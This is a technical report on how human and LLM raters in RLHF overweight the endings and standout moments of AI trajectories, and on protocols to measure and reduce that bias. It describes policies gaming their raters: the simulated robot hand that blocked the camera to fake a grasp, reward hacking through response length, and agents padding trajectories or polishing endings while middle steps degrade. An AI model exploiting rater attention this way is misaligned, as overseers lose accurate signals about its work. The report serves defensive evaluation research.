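# Rating protocols that stop human evaluators from judging AI behaviour by its ending and its standout moments

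## How people judge long sequences, and how a trained policy can exploit it

Nobody can write a scoring formula for many of the tasks people want AI systems to do. A program can determine who won a game of chess, but not whether a table is tidy or an answer is helpful. Developers therefore show samples of a system's behaviour to human judges and adjust the system until its behaviour gets better ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that the ratings depend on what the judges notice and how much weight they give it, and the system adapts to both.

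A trajectory is the full step-by-step record of what an AI system did on one task, and a segment is a continuous part of it. The policy is the trained system's rule for choosing its next action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A rater is a person who either scores trajectories one at a time, as in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), or says which of two is better. A language model that does this job is called an LLM judge.

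Raters are far too slow to judge everything a system does in training, so developers put a reward model in between: a model fitted to the raters' labels, whose output then serves as the score that training maximises. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, set out the loop that later work builds on. The policy acts and produces trajectories. The software cuts pairs of segments from them, one to two seconds long, and a rater picks the better of each pair. The reward model r̂ gives every step a number, and training adjusts those numbers until they predict the raters' choices through this formula:

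P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over segment 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ over segment 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over segment 2)]

If the rewards add up to 3 in one segment and 2 in the other, the model predicts that the rater will choose the first about 73% of the time. The policy then trains against r̂ and produces new behaviour, which the raters judge. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that using a plain sum treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the segment. By then, psychologists had spent more than twenty years collecting evidence that timing does affect people's judgements.

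### The peak-end rule

In the best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) put 32 male students through two cold-water trials. In one, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, he kept his other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant for most. The experimenters balanced the order of the trials and the choice of hand. They had told the students at the outset to expect three trials, and after the first two they let them choose which one to repeat.

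Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial, though none would have if they had been minimising pain. Their discomfort ratings, which they gave throughout on a dial from 0 to 14, help to explain the choice. At 60 seconds, discomfort was nearly the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), but it fell by an average of 2.65 points over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students who reported a drop of two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose it. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial, so reporting discomfort did not produce the effect.

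Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of that knowledge when choosing. Their choices correlated 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort and only 0.16 with their comparison of length. Kahneman and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to attention rather than forgetting.

The peak-end rule is the finding that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect is the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how they judge it afterwards. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) reported the fullest early test of duration neglect in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*. They picked twelve film clips with no plot, six pleasant (a puppy with a flower, penguins diving off a glacier) and six horrible (an amputation, victims of the Holocaust), and made a short version of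 each from roughly its first third. Thirty-two students saw half the clips short and half long, moving a slider to show how they felt second by second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised the average overall rating from 49.7 to 52.9 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The long versions of two clips, the puppy and the waves on a beach, scored lower than the short ones, although viewers had enjoyed nearly all of the added footage. For the horrible clips, the average rose from 55.2 to 65.3, but viewers also reported more distress while watching the long versions. The sum of the peak and final ratings correlated 0.78 with the overall rating for pleasant clips and 0.69 for horrible ones. When Fredrickson and Kahneman held that sum constant, the correlation between length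 and overall rating was close to zero in both groups (0.06 and −0.02).

In a second study, 96 other students ranked the same clips at the end of the session. Half knew beforehand that they would be asked to. For the horrible clips, length correlated less strongly with the rankings of students who had not been told (0.12) than with those of students who had (0.24), though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone designing a rating protocol would expect a difference in this direction, but the evidence for it is weak.

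### How much the middle counts

The peak-end label often covers two different claims. One is that people do not add up the moments of an episode when they judge it, and the other is that they pay almost no attention to the moments in the middle. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second, but the second matters more for how much bad behaviour a trained policy can show without being marked down.

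In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which both 1993 papers recount, people read a series of discomfort scores that a stranger had supposedly given at five-minute intervals, and judged how bad the episode had been as a whole. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8. Adding up the scores gives the opposite ranking (19 against 15), but a plain average also favours the longer series slightly (4.75 against 5), and the mean of peak and end favours it by a lot (6 against 8). Since both of these rules predict the direction of the difference, only its size supports the peak-end rule over the average. The cold-water choice is ambiguous in the same way, because the added half-minute was milder than what came before it and so lowered the average too. The film study could hardly separate peak and end from the average either. Fredrickson and Kahneman also computed each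 viewer's mean rating over the clip and found that it gave them no new information. For the horrible clips, the ending added nothing once they held the peak constant.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes from the literature that followed. The peak-end score correlated 0.581 with people's overall verdicts (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), so it accounts for about a third of the variation. It predicted verdicts better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the variability did, and duration had essentially no effect. Alaybek and colleagues describe the peak-end effect as robust across the boundary conditions they examined, and report that it was about as large as the effect of the plain average of all moments.

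In ordinary life, an episode with a better peak and a better ending is usually better overall. A score based on the peak and ending therefore rises and falls with a score for the whole episode, and the two are hard to separate in a study of naturally occurring episodes. For the same reason, a rating protocol can look sound when tested on an untrained system. It becomes unreliable if the two scores diverge, and optimising against the ratings is well suited to making them diverge.

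Some work does try to separate them. Li and Lapate, two psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed 60 students sequences of four to seven very short film clips that mixed pleasant and unpleasant material. They related each overall verdict to the peaks, the ending and an average weighted by clip length, and found a peak-end effect without duration neglect. The effect came mainly from negative moments, and the ending weighed more in longer sequences. The study was preregistered, but it is a conference poster with a modest sample. If the result holds up, people rating AI behaviour do take in the middle of a trajectory to some extent, but the ending influences them more as trajectories get longer.

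Studies of everyday well-being are even less consistent. Some find an effect of the peak alone, some of the end alone, and some of neither once the researchers control for the average. Alaybek and colleagues cite a 2016 article by Tully and Meyvis whose title denies that endings are inherently over-weighted. The rule's originators hedged it from the start. Kahneman and colleagues thought length would matter when an episode runs much longer or shorter than people expect, and suspected that the opening moments sometimes dominate. Fredrickson and Kahneman warned against applying results from clips of a minute or two to episodes lasting days or months.

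Most participants in these experiments judged how an experience had felt to them, whereas someone rating an AI system judges how well it performed. The closest evidence comes from people who judged someone else's experience. In the Varey and Kahneman experiment, participants judged a stranger's discomfort from a row of numbers. Peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in their verdicts, and length for only 3% more. In a study of colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 69 minutes, the attending doctor and nurse judged each patient's discomfort without seeing the patient's reports. Their verdicts also tracked the worst and last moments rather than the length. The pattern therefore extends to judgments of other people's discomfort, but we can only infer that it also applies to judgments of the quality of a robot's movements or a software agent's work. These studies also measured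 only people's ratings or choices, and none trained a policy on them.

### What a policy gains from a good ending

Suppose the inference holds exactly, so that a rater's score is the mean of the best and last steps. (The rule uses the most *intense* step, which could also be a terrible one, as discussed below.) Suppose also that every step matters equally to the person who wants the task done, so that the fair score is the mean of all the steps. One trajectory has ten steps of quality 6, and another has eight steps of quality 4 followed by two of quality 9.

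| Trajectory | Mean | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Eight steps of 4, then two of 9 | 5.0 | 9 |
| The same, with one middle step raised from 4 to 8 | 5.4 | 9 |
| The same, with the last step raised from 9 to 10 | 5.1 | 10 |
| The same, with all eight early steps lowered from 4 to 2 | 3.4 | 9 |

The rater prefers the second trajectory to the first, although it is worse on average. But training depends on how the rating responds to the next change the policy could make. Doubling the quality of an ordinary middle step does not change the rating, while adding one point to the last step raises it by a full point. The first eight steps could also get much worse without lowering the rating, which is the more worrying row if those steps include checking a backup before deleting files.

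Real raters are surely not that extreme, so suppose a rater's score is a blend, with weight w on the peak-end score and 1 − w on the mean. The even trajectory still scores 6, while the uneven one scores 5 + 4w and wins when w is above one quarter. At exactly one quarter, an extra point on a middle step that stays below the peak adds 0.075 to the score, while an extra point on the last step adds 0.325, over four times as much. So a rater who judges mostly by the average can still train the policy to do the wrong thing, at least when improving one step takes about as much effort as improving another.

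This report calls the result exploitation of rater attention, meaning that a policy gains ratings by improving what raters notice while what they overlook stays poor or gets worse. This requires a reward model that learns the raters' bias, as well as biased raters. Whether the model can learn the bias depends on the model's form. A model that takes the whole record as input and returns one number can weight position directly. The 2017 model adds up a separate reward for each step, so it cannot represent that a step came last unless the observation itself shows this. It can still credit whatever tends to be on screen at the end, such as a finished pose or a success message, and the policy can then produce more of that. Finally, the policy must face a trade-off, because a slanted score may do little harm if the policy can easily do every step well.

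Two complications keep the example from being a general recipe. If the most intense moment is a blunder, the peak pulls the score down, and the policy gains by avoiding conspicuous errors, or by making its errors inconspicuous. Second, the last step often does deserve extra weight. Someone who asks for a repaired program cares a great deal about whether it runs at the end. The bias is only the weight beyond what the ending is worth for the task, which is why a designer has to decide what each part of a trajectory is worth before calling a rater biased. (Outcome bias, judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out beyond what the result reveals about the decision, is a separate error that tends to strike at the same place.)

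### The robot hand, and the case nobody has documented

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the 2017 paper, describes the standard example of a policy fooling its raters. The paper itself does not report it. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged it from video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier for the evaluators to estimate.

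This case is more valuable than another rating experiment because it is evidence of how a trained policy behaves under human judges, although OpenAI gives no figures for how often the behaviour occurred. But the policy exploited the camera view. Raters could not tell a grasp from a near miss at any point in the clip, so a rater who weighed every frame equally would also have been fooled. Measures against overweighting endings would not have helped, but better visual cues did. Later experiments in which trained language models mislead their raters are related to this case.

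Searches of the preprint literature found no documented case of a policy that learned to polish its endings or stage its standout moments while the rest of its behaviour stayed poor. This is weak evidence that none exists. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) does apply the peak-end rule to people judging videos of trajectories, and predicts that they will give extra weight to later and more intense parts. It raises this as a caution about method, and its experiments did not measure the effect.

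The documented cases involve other surface features, mainly length. *ODIN* (2024) uses the length of a language model's responses as a gauge of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better), because policies tend to write longer answers when it begins. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also treats length as a superficial feature that reward models may exploit, and reports shorter responses from policies trained on its modified reward model. These findings are compatible with duration neglect, which concerns how little the time spent in an episode counts in hindsight, because the length of an answer is a visible property of the thing being judged. More recent work covers more features, but not endings. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes paired training runs that differ only in the reward model's final layer, after which an LLM judge checks the policies'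 answers for needless verbosity, unsupported confidence and sycophancy, none of which depends on where in the answer the good work appears.

One reason for the gap may be that many experiments could not have revealed the problem. Researchers often replace raters with a program that computes the preferred trajectory from the task's true reward. Such a program adds up every step correctly, so it has no peak-end bias for a policy to exploit. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of the field from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with human participants other than their authors. When people did judge, the material was often too short to reveal the bias. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the clips lasted a second or two and started and stopped at arbitrary points in the task.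 According to the paper's appendix, raters were also told not to favor one kind of peak. If a robot arm reaching for a target was near it for a while and then far away, they were to rate that as worse than a middling distance throughout.

Today's agents produce trajectories long enough for this problem to arise, and LLM judges now do much of the rating. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score whole agent trajectories, takes each label from the median score of three LLM judges, and humans audited a sample. The two human annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, between 0.71 and 0.86. This suggests that their ratings weren't very noisy, but it is little evidence against a shared bias, because two people who both overweigh the ending will also agree with each other.

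If a policy performs well only at the end or in brief moments, biased raters may not be the cause. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) describes a peak bias that arises inside the learning algorithm, in its own estimates of how valuable situations are, with no human judgement involved. Christiano and colleagues saw a different failure in the video game Pong when they collected all the labels at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. A program produced those labels, so rater attention could not have caused the failure. To show that raters are responsible, one has to show that they overweight certain moments and that a policy trained on labels without that bias behaves differently.

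## Measuring which moments raters weigh

A designer can find out whether raters overweight endings or standout moments from a set of trajectories and some ratings, without training anything. This is worth doing before choosing a remedy, because the direction of the bias can't safely be assumed. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, say that what people saw last usually weighs most in memory, followed by what they saw first and then the middle. But *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) cites work by Desai and colleagues in which a period of poor reliability reduced people's trust in a robot more the earlier it came. A protocol that reduces the influence of endings would do little about raters who had made up their minds by the fifth step.

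### Regressing overall ratings on step scores

The cheapest method is a regression. One group of raters scores every step of each trajectory, another group gives each whole trajectory a single rating, and the analyst fits

overall rating = b₀ + b₁ × mean + b₂ × peak + b₃ × end + b₄ × duration + error

The mean, peak and end come from the step scores, and duration is the number of steps. If raters weigh all steps equally, b₁ will be large and b₂ and b₃ close to zero. The duration term tests for duration neglect, but only on tasks where extra steps should change the verdict. Separate terms for the best and worst steps are safer than a single peak term, because the effect in Li and Lapate's film-clip study came mainly from unpleasant moments. A term for the first step would measure the influence of early impressions.

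The last step also counts towards the mean, so its full weight is b₃ plus b₁ divided by the number of steps. If a fit on 20-step trajectories gives b₁ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.3, an extra point on the last step raises the rating by 0.33, eleven times the 0.03 from an extra point on an ordinary middle step.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers mark each of a chatbot's replies during a conversation and then rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5 in the same interface. They note that this may have made the two kinds of judgment correlate. Someone who has just scored twenty steps may also pay more attention to the middle than an ordinary rater would, which would hide the bias being measured. Having one group score the steps and another rate the whole trajectory avoids both problems, provided that the people scoring steps don't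 know how the trajectory ended.

The harder problem is that good trajectories tend to have good endings. If the mean and the ending are the only two predictors and correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, and the analyst needs roughly five times as many trajectories to compensate. Fewer are needed if the analyst deliberately includes plenty that start well and end badly and plenty that do the reverse.

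Researchers have used relatives of this method on people's ratings for a long time. Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, had viewers rate the picture quality of a three-minute video continuously, and also give overall ratings to stretches of 10 to 180 seconds. They linked the two with a non-linear average and a weight that decays exponentially with a moment's distance from the end. The appeal of that form is that a single number describes how far back raters look. If the weight falls as e^(−age/15), with age in seconds, a moment 15 seconds before the end counts 37% as much as the last one, and a moment a minute before the end counts less than 2%. (The 15 is only an illustration.)

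A regression can still mislead, because a trajectory with a good ending may also be good in ways that the step scores missed. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. This could be a recency effect, or it could be because a successful suggestion is what the user came for.

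### Planting the same flaw early, midway and late

An experiment avoids the problem of hidden differences. The designer makes three copies of a clean trajectory and plants the same flaw near the start of one, in the middle of another and near the end of the third. Different raters see each version, since anyone who saw two would spot the difference. Each version's drop in rating from the clean original shows how much the flaw counts in that position.

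The numbers in this example are invented. A software agent updates customer records in 40 trajectories of 30 steps each. The flaw is that the agent skips one check that a record belongs to the right customer. The record happens to be the right one, so the result doesn't change. The last column gives the drop in a reference score, which comes from a costly but more trustworthy assessment in which experts checked every step against a written standard.

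| Version | Average rating (1–10) | Drop in rating | Drop in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.8 | – | – |
| Check skipped at step 4 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Check skipped at step 15 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Check skipped at step 27 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The flaw lowers the rating five times as much near the end as in the middle. To check whether chance could explain this, the analyst calculates the difference in rating between the middle and late versions of each of the 40 trajectories. The differences average 1.2 points. If their standard deviation is 1.9, the standard error is 1.9/√40 = 0.3 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

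Compared with the reference column, raters deduct only 0.3 points too many for the late flaw but 0.9 too few for the middle one, which deserves a deduction of 1.2. The bigger need is therefore to make raters notice the middle, but someone who had only the ratings might try to make them care less about endings instead.

An average drop of 0.3 points could mean that every rater took off 0.3, or that one in five noticed the flaw and took off 1.5. Asking raters afterwards whether anything went wrong, and where, separates the two cases. They need different remedies, because instructions on how to weigh a flaw don't help raters who missed it.

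The same design can test the effect of standout moments. The designer makes two versions with the skipped check at the same step, one silent and one with a red warning on the screen. If both have the same reference score, any further drop in the rating when the warning appears is due to how noticeable the skipped check is. Comparing a showy success in the middle with a dull one of equal value tests whether being noticeable also raises ratings.

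The main hazard is that an early mistake can affect later steps. An agent that opens the wrong file at step 4 may spend the next 26 steps on it, which makes that version worse than one with the same mistake at step 27. The designer therefore has to choose a flaw that doesn't affect the rest of the trajectory, such as the skipped check, or re-run the later steps and include the damage in the reference score. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does the latter in a simulated customer-support desk. It edits one step of a correct run and replays the edited calls, so every later response comes from the environment. Raters may also react to signs of editing. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) guards against this with 60 control trajectories that contain only harmless edits, such as reordered fields.

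Television engineers have run versions of this test on people. In 30-second clips, the same picture faults lowered ratings by about half a point more on a five-point scale when they came in the last ten seconds rather than the first ten. In *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, Hands and Avons (2001) reported both effects for faults that come and go. Judging picture quality is more like rating a robot video than holding a hand in cold water is, but the viewers weren't judging how well anyone performed a task.

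For LLM judges, the clean original matters even more, because some of them flag nearly everything. Mohammadi tested LLM judges on 300 faulty trajectories and 100 clean ones. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty trajectories, which looks superb until one learns that it also flagged all of the clean ones. The useful figure is paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty trajectories flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

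For four categories of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults. Its Δ was zero because the text it read was the same for the faulty and clean runs. When told to check each step of the full record, the same model caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the clean runs. Ghafouri found the same pattern with six judges on medical-record tasks. For errors that left the answer unchanged, Δ was about zero when the judges saw only the final answer and about 0.8 when they saw the whole trajectory.

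*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) offers a version for judges that compare pairs. The software damages a good trajectory and shows the judge both versions to pick the better one, so the right answer is known without human labelling. Of the nine kinds of damage, some corrupt a single tool call, such as by changing an argument, swapping the tool's name or altering the returned result. Others remove an intermediate step, cut the trajectory off at its midpoint, or pad it with repeated steps to test whether the judge simply prefers longer trajectories. The judge sees each pair in both orders.

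BabelJudge so far offers a design for trajectories but no findings about them. KC's results are for ordinary text and come from one small model and ten reference texts in each of four languages. In English, the judge preferred the undamaged text 81.5% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of items, so a position test on such a judge would need many repetitions. The nine kinds of damage also do not include moving one flaw from early to late. A designer can easily add this by corrupting the same sort of argument at steps 4, 15 and 27 and comparing how often the judge still picks the original.

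The test should present behaviour the same way the real protocol does, whoever the judges are. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* describes showing pairs of short videos side by side, because a rater who watches them one after the other may anchor on the first. The test also needs repeating during training, because a partly trained policy is in effect a different agent from the one tested earlier. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so in general they don't carry over from one agent to another.

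### Learning the weights from raters' choices

Both methods described so far need extra material, either step scores or edited trajectories. A third approach is to build the weights into the reward model and try to infer them from the raters' ordinary labels.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped the assumption that raters judge each step in isolation. In their model the score of a trajectory is

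Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, and h is a hidden memory that the model updates at every step. In one of their five simulated tasks, reaching a treasure earns nothing unless the agent has already picked up a key, and the recorded situation shows only the agent's position. The model has to work out from scores of whole trajectories that an earlier visit to the key matters. Policies trained with the best version of the model came close to those trained on the true reward, and on two tasks did better.

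A program supplied all the labels, so the experiment shows that such a model can recover dependence on earlier steps, but not how people weigh those steps. Early and colleagues point out that h could stand for a fact about the environment, like the key, or for the rater's psychology, including cognitive biases. So a model flexible enough to learn about the key can also learn the peak-end rule.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) keeps the 2017 formula of Christiano and colleagues but replaces each segment's plain sum of rewards with an explicitly weighted sum, Σ w_t r̂_t.

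The reward r̂_t depends on everything up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole segment, including later steps. The weights in a segment add up to one. Kim and colleagues labelled the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task. Across four simulated maze tasks, policies trained on the resulting rewards scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for policies trained on rewards from a model that scores each step in isolation and 59 for policies trained on the task's true reward. In the segments Kim and colleagues plot, the weights spike at events such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over.

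The labels constrain only the weighted sum of the rewards, so those spikes alone don't show which moments the raters attended to. A step with weight 0.8 and reward 1 contributes the same amount as one with weight 0.4 and reward 2. Even if a spike does reflect the raters' attention, they may be right to weigh that moment heavily, since flipping over ruins the run.

The ambiguity matters because the policy is trained on r̂_t alone, without the weights. If the weights had absorbed a bias, dropping them would remove some of that bias from the policy's incentives, but if they had absorbed real importance, that information would be lost. I know of no way to tell from the fit which has happened, so the practical answer is to take r̂_t from independent step scores and fit only the weights, perhaps one for each tenth of the trajectory, which is the same regression as before with time divided more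 finely.

A successor, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps the weighted sum but takes the weights from expert demonstrations. These weights indicate which steps matter for behaving like an expert, so they can't show what raters attend to.

### When the ending deserves its weight

A heavy weight on the ending is a bias only where it exceeds what the ending is worth, and the literature on preference models has precise ways of defining that worth. Let V*(s) be the total reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards if it always acts as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) the same total if it first takes action a. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare three quantities that a rater might be judging by:

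- Partial return = Σ r_t, the reward collected within the segment.
- Regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)], the amount lost through actions that fell short of the best available.
- Change in expected return = Σ r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start), the reward collected plus the improvement in prospects.

Their driving game shows how these differ. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. A car starts seven moves from the goal, so V*(s_start) is 50 − 7 = 43. In segment A it drives three moves towards the goal, and in segment B it drives three moves away and picks up a coin.

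| | Partial return | V* at the end | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the goal | −3 | 46 | −3 + 46 − 43 = 0 | 0 |
| B: away, with a coin | −2 | 40 | −2 + 40 − 43 = −5 | 5 |

B scores higher on partial return, even though it is clearly the worse driving. A scores higher on change in expected return because that measure includes the value of the state in which the segment ends. A rater who judges this way correctly puts a lot of weight on the final state.

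Regret gives the same ranking as change in expected return in a game without chance, but the two can differ when chance is involved. If an agent turns down a guaranteed 40 points for a 90% chance of 50, it has chosen well, because the gamble is worth 45 on average. If it then loses, its regret is still zero, but its change in expected return is −45. Change in expected return is therefore the right measure of how things now stand but a poor measure of how good the decision was.

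People seem to look ahead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in earlier work by Knox and others, regret and change in expected return (equivalent in those tasks) fitted human preferences better than partial return did. *SP3O* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that people may prefer one of two segments with equal partial returns because of where it ends. Raters can also learn to follow a chosen model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test this in their own experiments.

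This defence of giving endings extra weight applies to segments that stop partway through a task. Once a task is over, no further reward is possible, so V*(s_end) is zero. Extra weight on the end of a complete trajectory is justified only if the task itself gives a reward there, such as the 50 points for reaching the goal.

None of the formulas can settle a real case, because V* depends on a reward function that nobody has been able to write down, so the designer needs a reference score. The analyst runs the same regression on both the ratings and the reference scores, and counts only the difference between the two weights on the ending as bias.

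The reference that raters are measured against has to reflect what happens in the middle of an episode. The environment's reward at the end is a natural candidate. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats it as the ground truth, which evaluators can't routinely consult because doing so is expensive, slow or, in a live system, destructive. But a reward that checks only the result misses everything else. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's original grader passed all 38 trajectories from which a required laboratory check had been deleted, so a rater who ignored the missing checks would look perfect when measured against it.

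### Four levels of evidence

Evidence that a countermeasure works can come at four levels, each closer to what the designer wants.

| Level | What improves | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raters' weights shift | Repeat the regression or planted-flaw test under the new protocol |
| 2 | Labels agree better with a reference score | Compare both on the same trajectories |
| 3 | The learned reward improves | Compare the reward model with the reference on trajectories it hasn't seen |
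| 4 | A policy trained on the labels exploits raters less | Train policies under both protocols and score their behaviour with the reference |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the invented example above, an instruction to ignore the ending might cut the rating drop for a late flaw from 1.5 points to 0.3. The weights would then be nearly even, which counts as success at level 1. But the late flaw should lower the rating by 1.2 points, so the labels would be further from the reference than before.

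Better labels also may not help if the reward model cannot represent the information in them. Early and colleagues trained models with and without memory on the same labels. On the key task, the model without memory predicted trajectory scores with an average squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the models with memory.

Between levels 3 and 4, average accuracy can hide the mistakes that misdirect training. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes training agents by comparing several attempts at the same task, warns that a reward model can do well on accuracy and mean error and still rank a worse attempt above a better one, so that training reinforces the wrong behaviour. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) also points out that developers fit the reward to judgments of whole segments but then use it to score single steps, where it is less reliable. In its simulated robot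 tasks, policies did better when training used segment-level signals throughout.

Level 4 therefore needs a closed-loop test, which trains policies on labels from different protocols and compares their behaviour. The sign of exploitation is that ratings rise during training while the reference score stays flat or falls. Kim and colleagues trained many policies and scored them on the task's true reward, but they varied the reward model and kept the labelling protocol fixed, so their results can't show whether a different protocol would have left the policies less to exploit.

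## Labelling segments and adjusting for their length

If raters give endings too much weight when they judge a whole trajectory, a designer can have them label segments instead. Software then combines the labels using weights the designer chose beforehand, so those weights determine how much the ending counts. It remains uncertain whether the segment labels are any good, and whether a policy can exploit the way they are combined.

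### The procedure

Suppose an agent spends an hour moving a company's customer records to a new database. It copies the records badly for 40 minutes, checks them with middling care for 15, and spends the last 5 writing an excellent summary. Raters score these segments 3, 5 and 9 out of 10.

The software first has to divide the recording into segments, using a rule that the policy cannot influence. Starting a new segment whenever the agent announces a new stage of its plan makes the segments easy to follow, but it lets the policy put its poor work into one long segment and spread its good work over many short ones. If the agent announced five stages while writing the summary and each earned a 9, the plain mean of the seven segments would be (3 + 5 + 5 × 9)/7 = 7.6, although the work was the same.

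Cutting every five minutes by the clock avoids this. Picking the position of the first cut at random after the trajectory is over is safer still, because the policy then can't learn to do something impressive just before each boundary. Outside events, such as a new customer message, also make good boundaries if the agent can't cause them.

The position of the cuts can matter even when the weights correct for the number of segments. Ariely and Zauberman (2003), in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, report that in four experiments, breaks at an episode's high and low points changed people's overall evaluation of it and their predictions of what would come next. A policy that could place the cuts might therefore influence the labels as well as the weights.

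The software then shuffles segments from many trajectories together, so that a rater doesn't carry an impression from the middle of a trajectory into its ending. However, some segments make sense only in context. For example, copying records without a test looks careless unless the rater knows that the agent ran the test ten minutes earlier. A short factual note describing the state of the task when the segment begins can provide that context. The alternative is to give up shuffling and show the rater everything that came before the segment (prefix-only rating, covered in the next section).

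Raters also use scales differently, and shuffled segments from one trajectory may go to a dozen of them. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, met the same problem with pain ratings and put each person's ratings on a common scale:

T = 50 + 10 × (rating − that person's mean) / that person's standard deviation

This conversion works only if every rater gets a random mixture of segments. If one rater labelled only endings, the conversion would set that rater's average score to 50 and erase any real difference between endings and middles.

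The last step is to combine the labels, which raters shouldn't do themselves, even with all the segment scores in front of them. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) repeated Varey and Kahneman's experiment with a stranger's discomfort scores. In the first of three experiments, 113 students judged 36 episodes lasting 15 to 50 minutes. Some saw the scores as a list of numbers and others as a bar chart. A third group saw a list with empty spaces up to the 50-minute maximum, to test whether a reminder of how long episodes could last was enough to change their judgments.

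In the experiments, charts could eliminate duration neglect. Liersch and McKenzie's explanation is that a list of numbers is easier to average, while bars are easier to add up. If so, the layout of segment scores on a page can change how a rater combines them, whereas a formula combines them the same way for every trajectory.

### Three meanings of "duration-normalised"

When designers say that labels are normalised for duration, they may only mean that all the clips have the same length. If each clip got the score of the stretch it came from, twelve five-minute clips of the database job would get eight 3s, three 5s and one 9, for a mean of 48/12 = 4.0.

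The phrase can also mean a score per unit of time. This suits countable things, such as records copied correctly per minute. It makes little sense for quality grades. If 40 minutes of copying gets a 3 and a 5-minute summary gets a 9, the copying scores 0.075 points per minute and the summary 1.8, so the summary would count as 24 times as good.

Or it can mean a duration-weighted average, which multiplies each score by the length of its segment:

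Σ (length × score) / Σ length = (40 × 3 + 15 × 5 + 5 × 9) / 60 = 4.0

This agrees with the result for equal clips. The plain mean of the three scores is 5.67, because it gives the five-minute segment the same weight as the forty-minute one. A rater who followed the peak-end rule exactly would give the hour a 9, since the summary is both the best segment and the last one.

A score of 4.0 describes the hour reasonably well, but the weighted mean is a much riskier training target because the policy controls how long each segment lasts. Suppose the agent adds 60 minutes of easy filler before the summary, such as reformatting records that were already fine, and raters who see these clips out of context give them a 7 for neat work. The weighted mean rises to (240 + 60 × 7)/120 = 5.5, even though the company is no better off and has waited twice as long.

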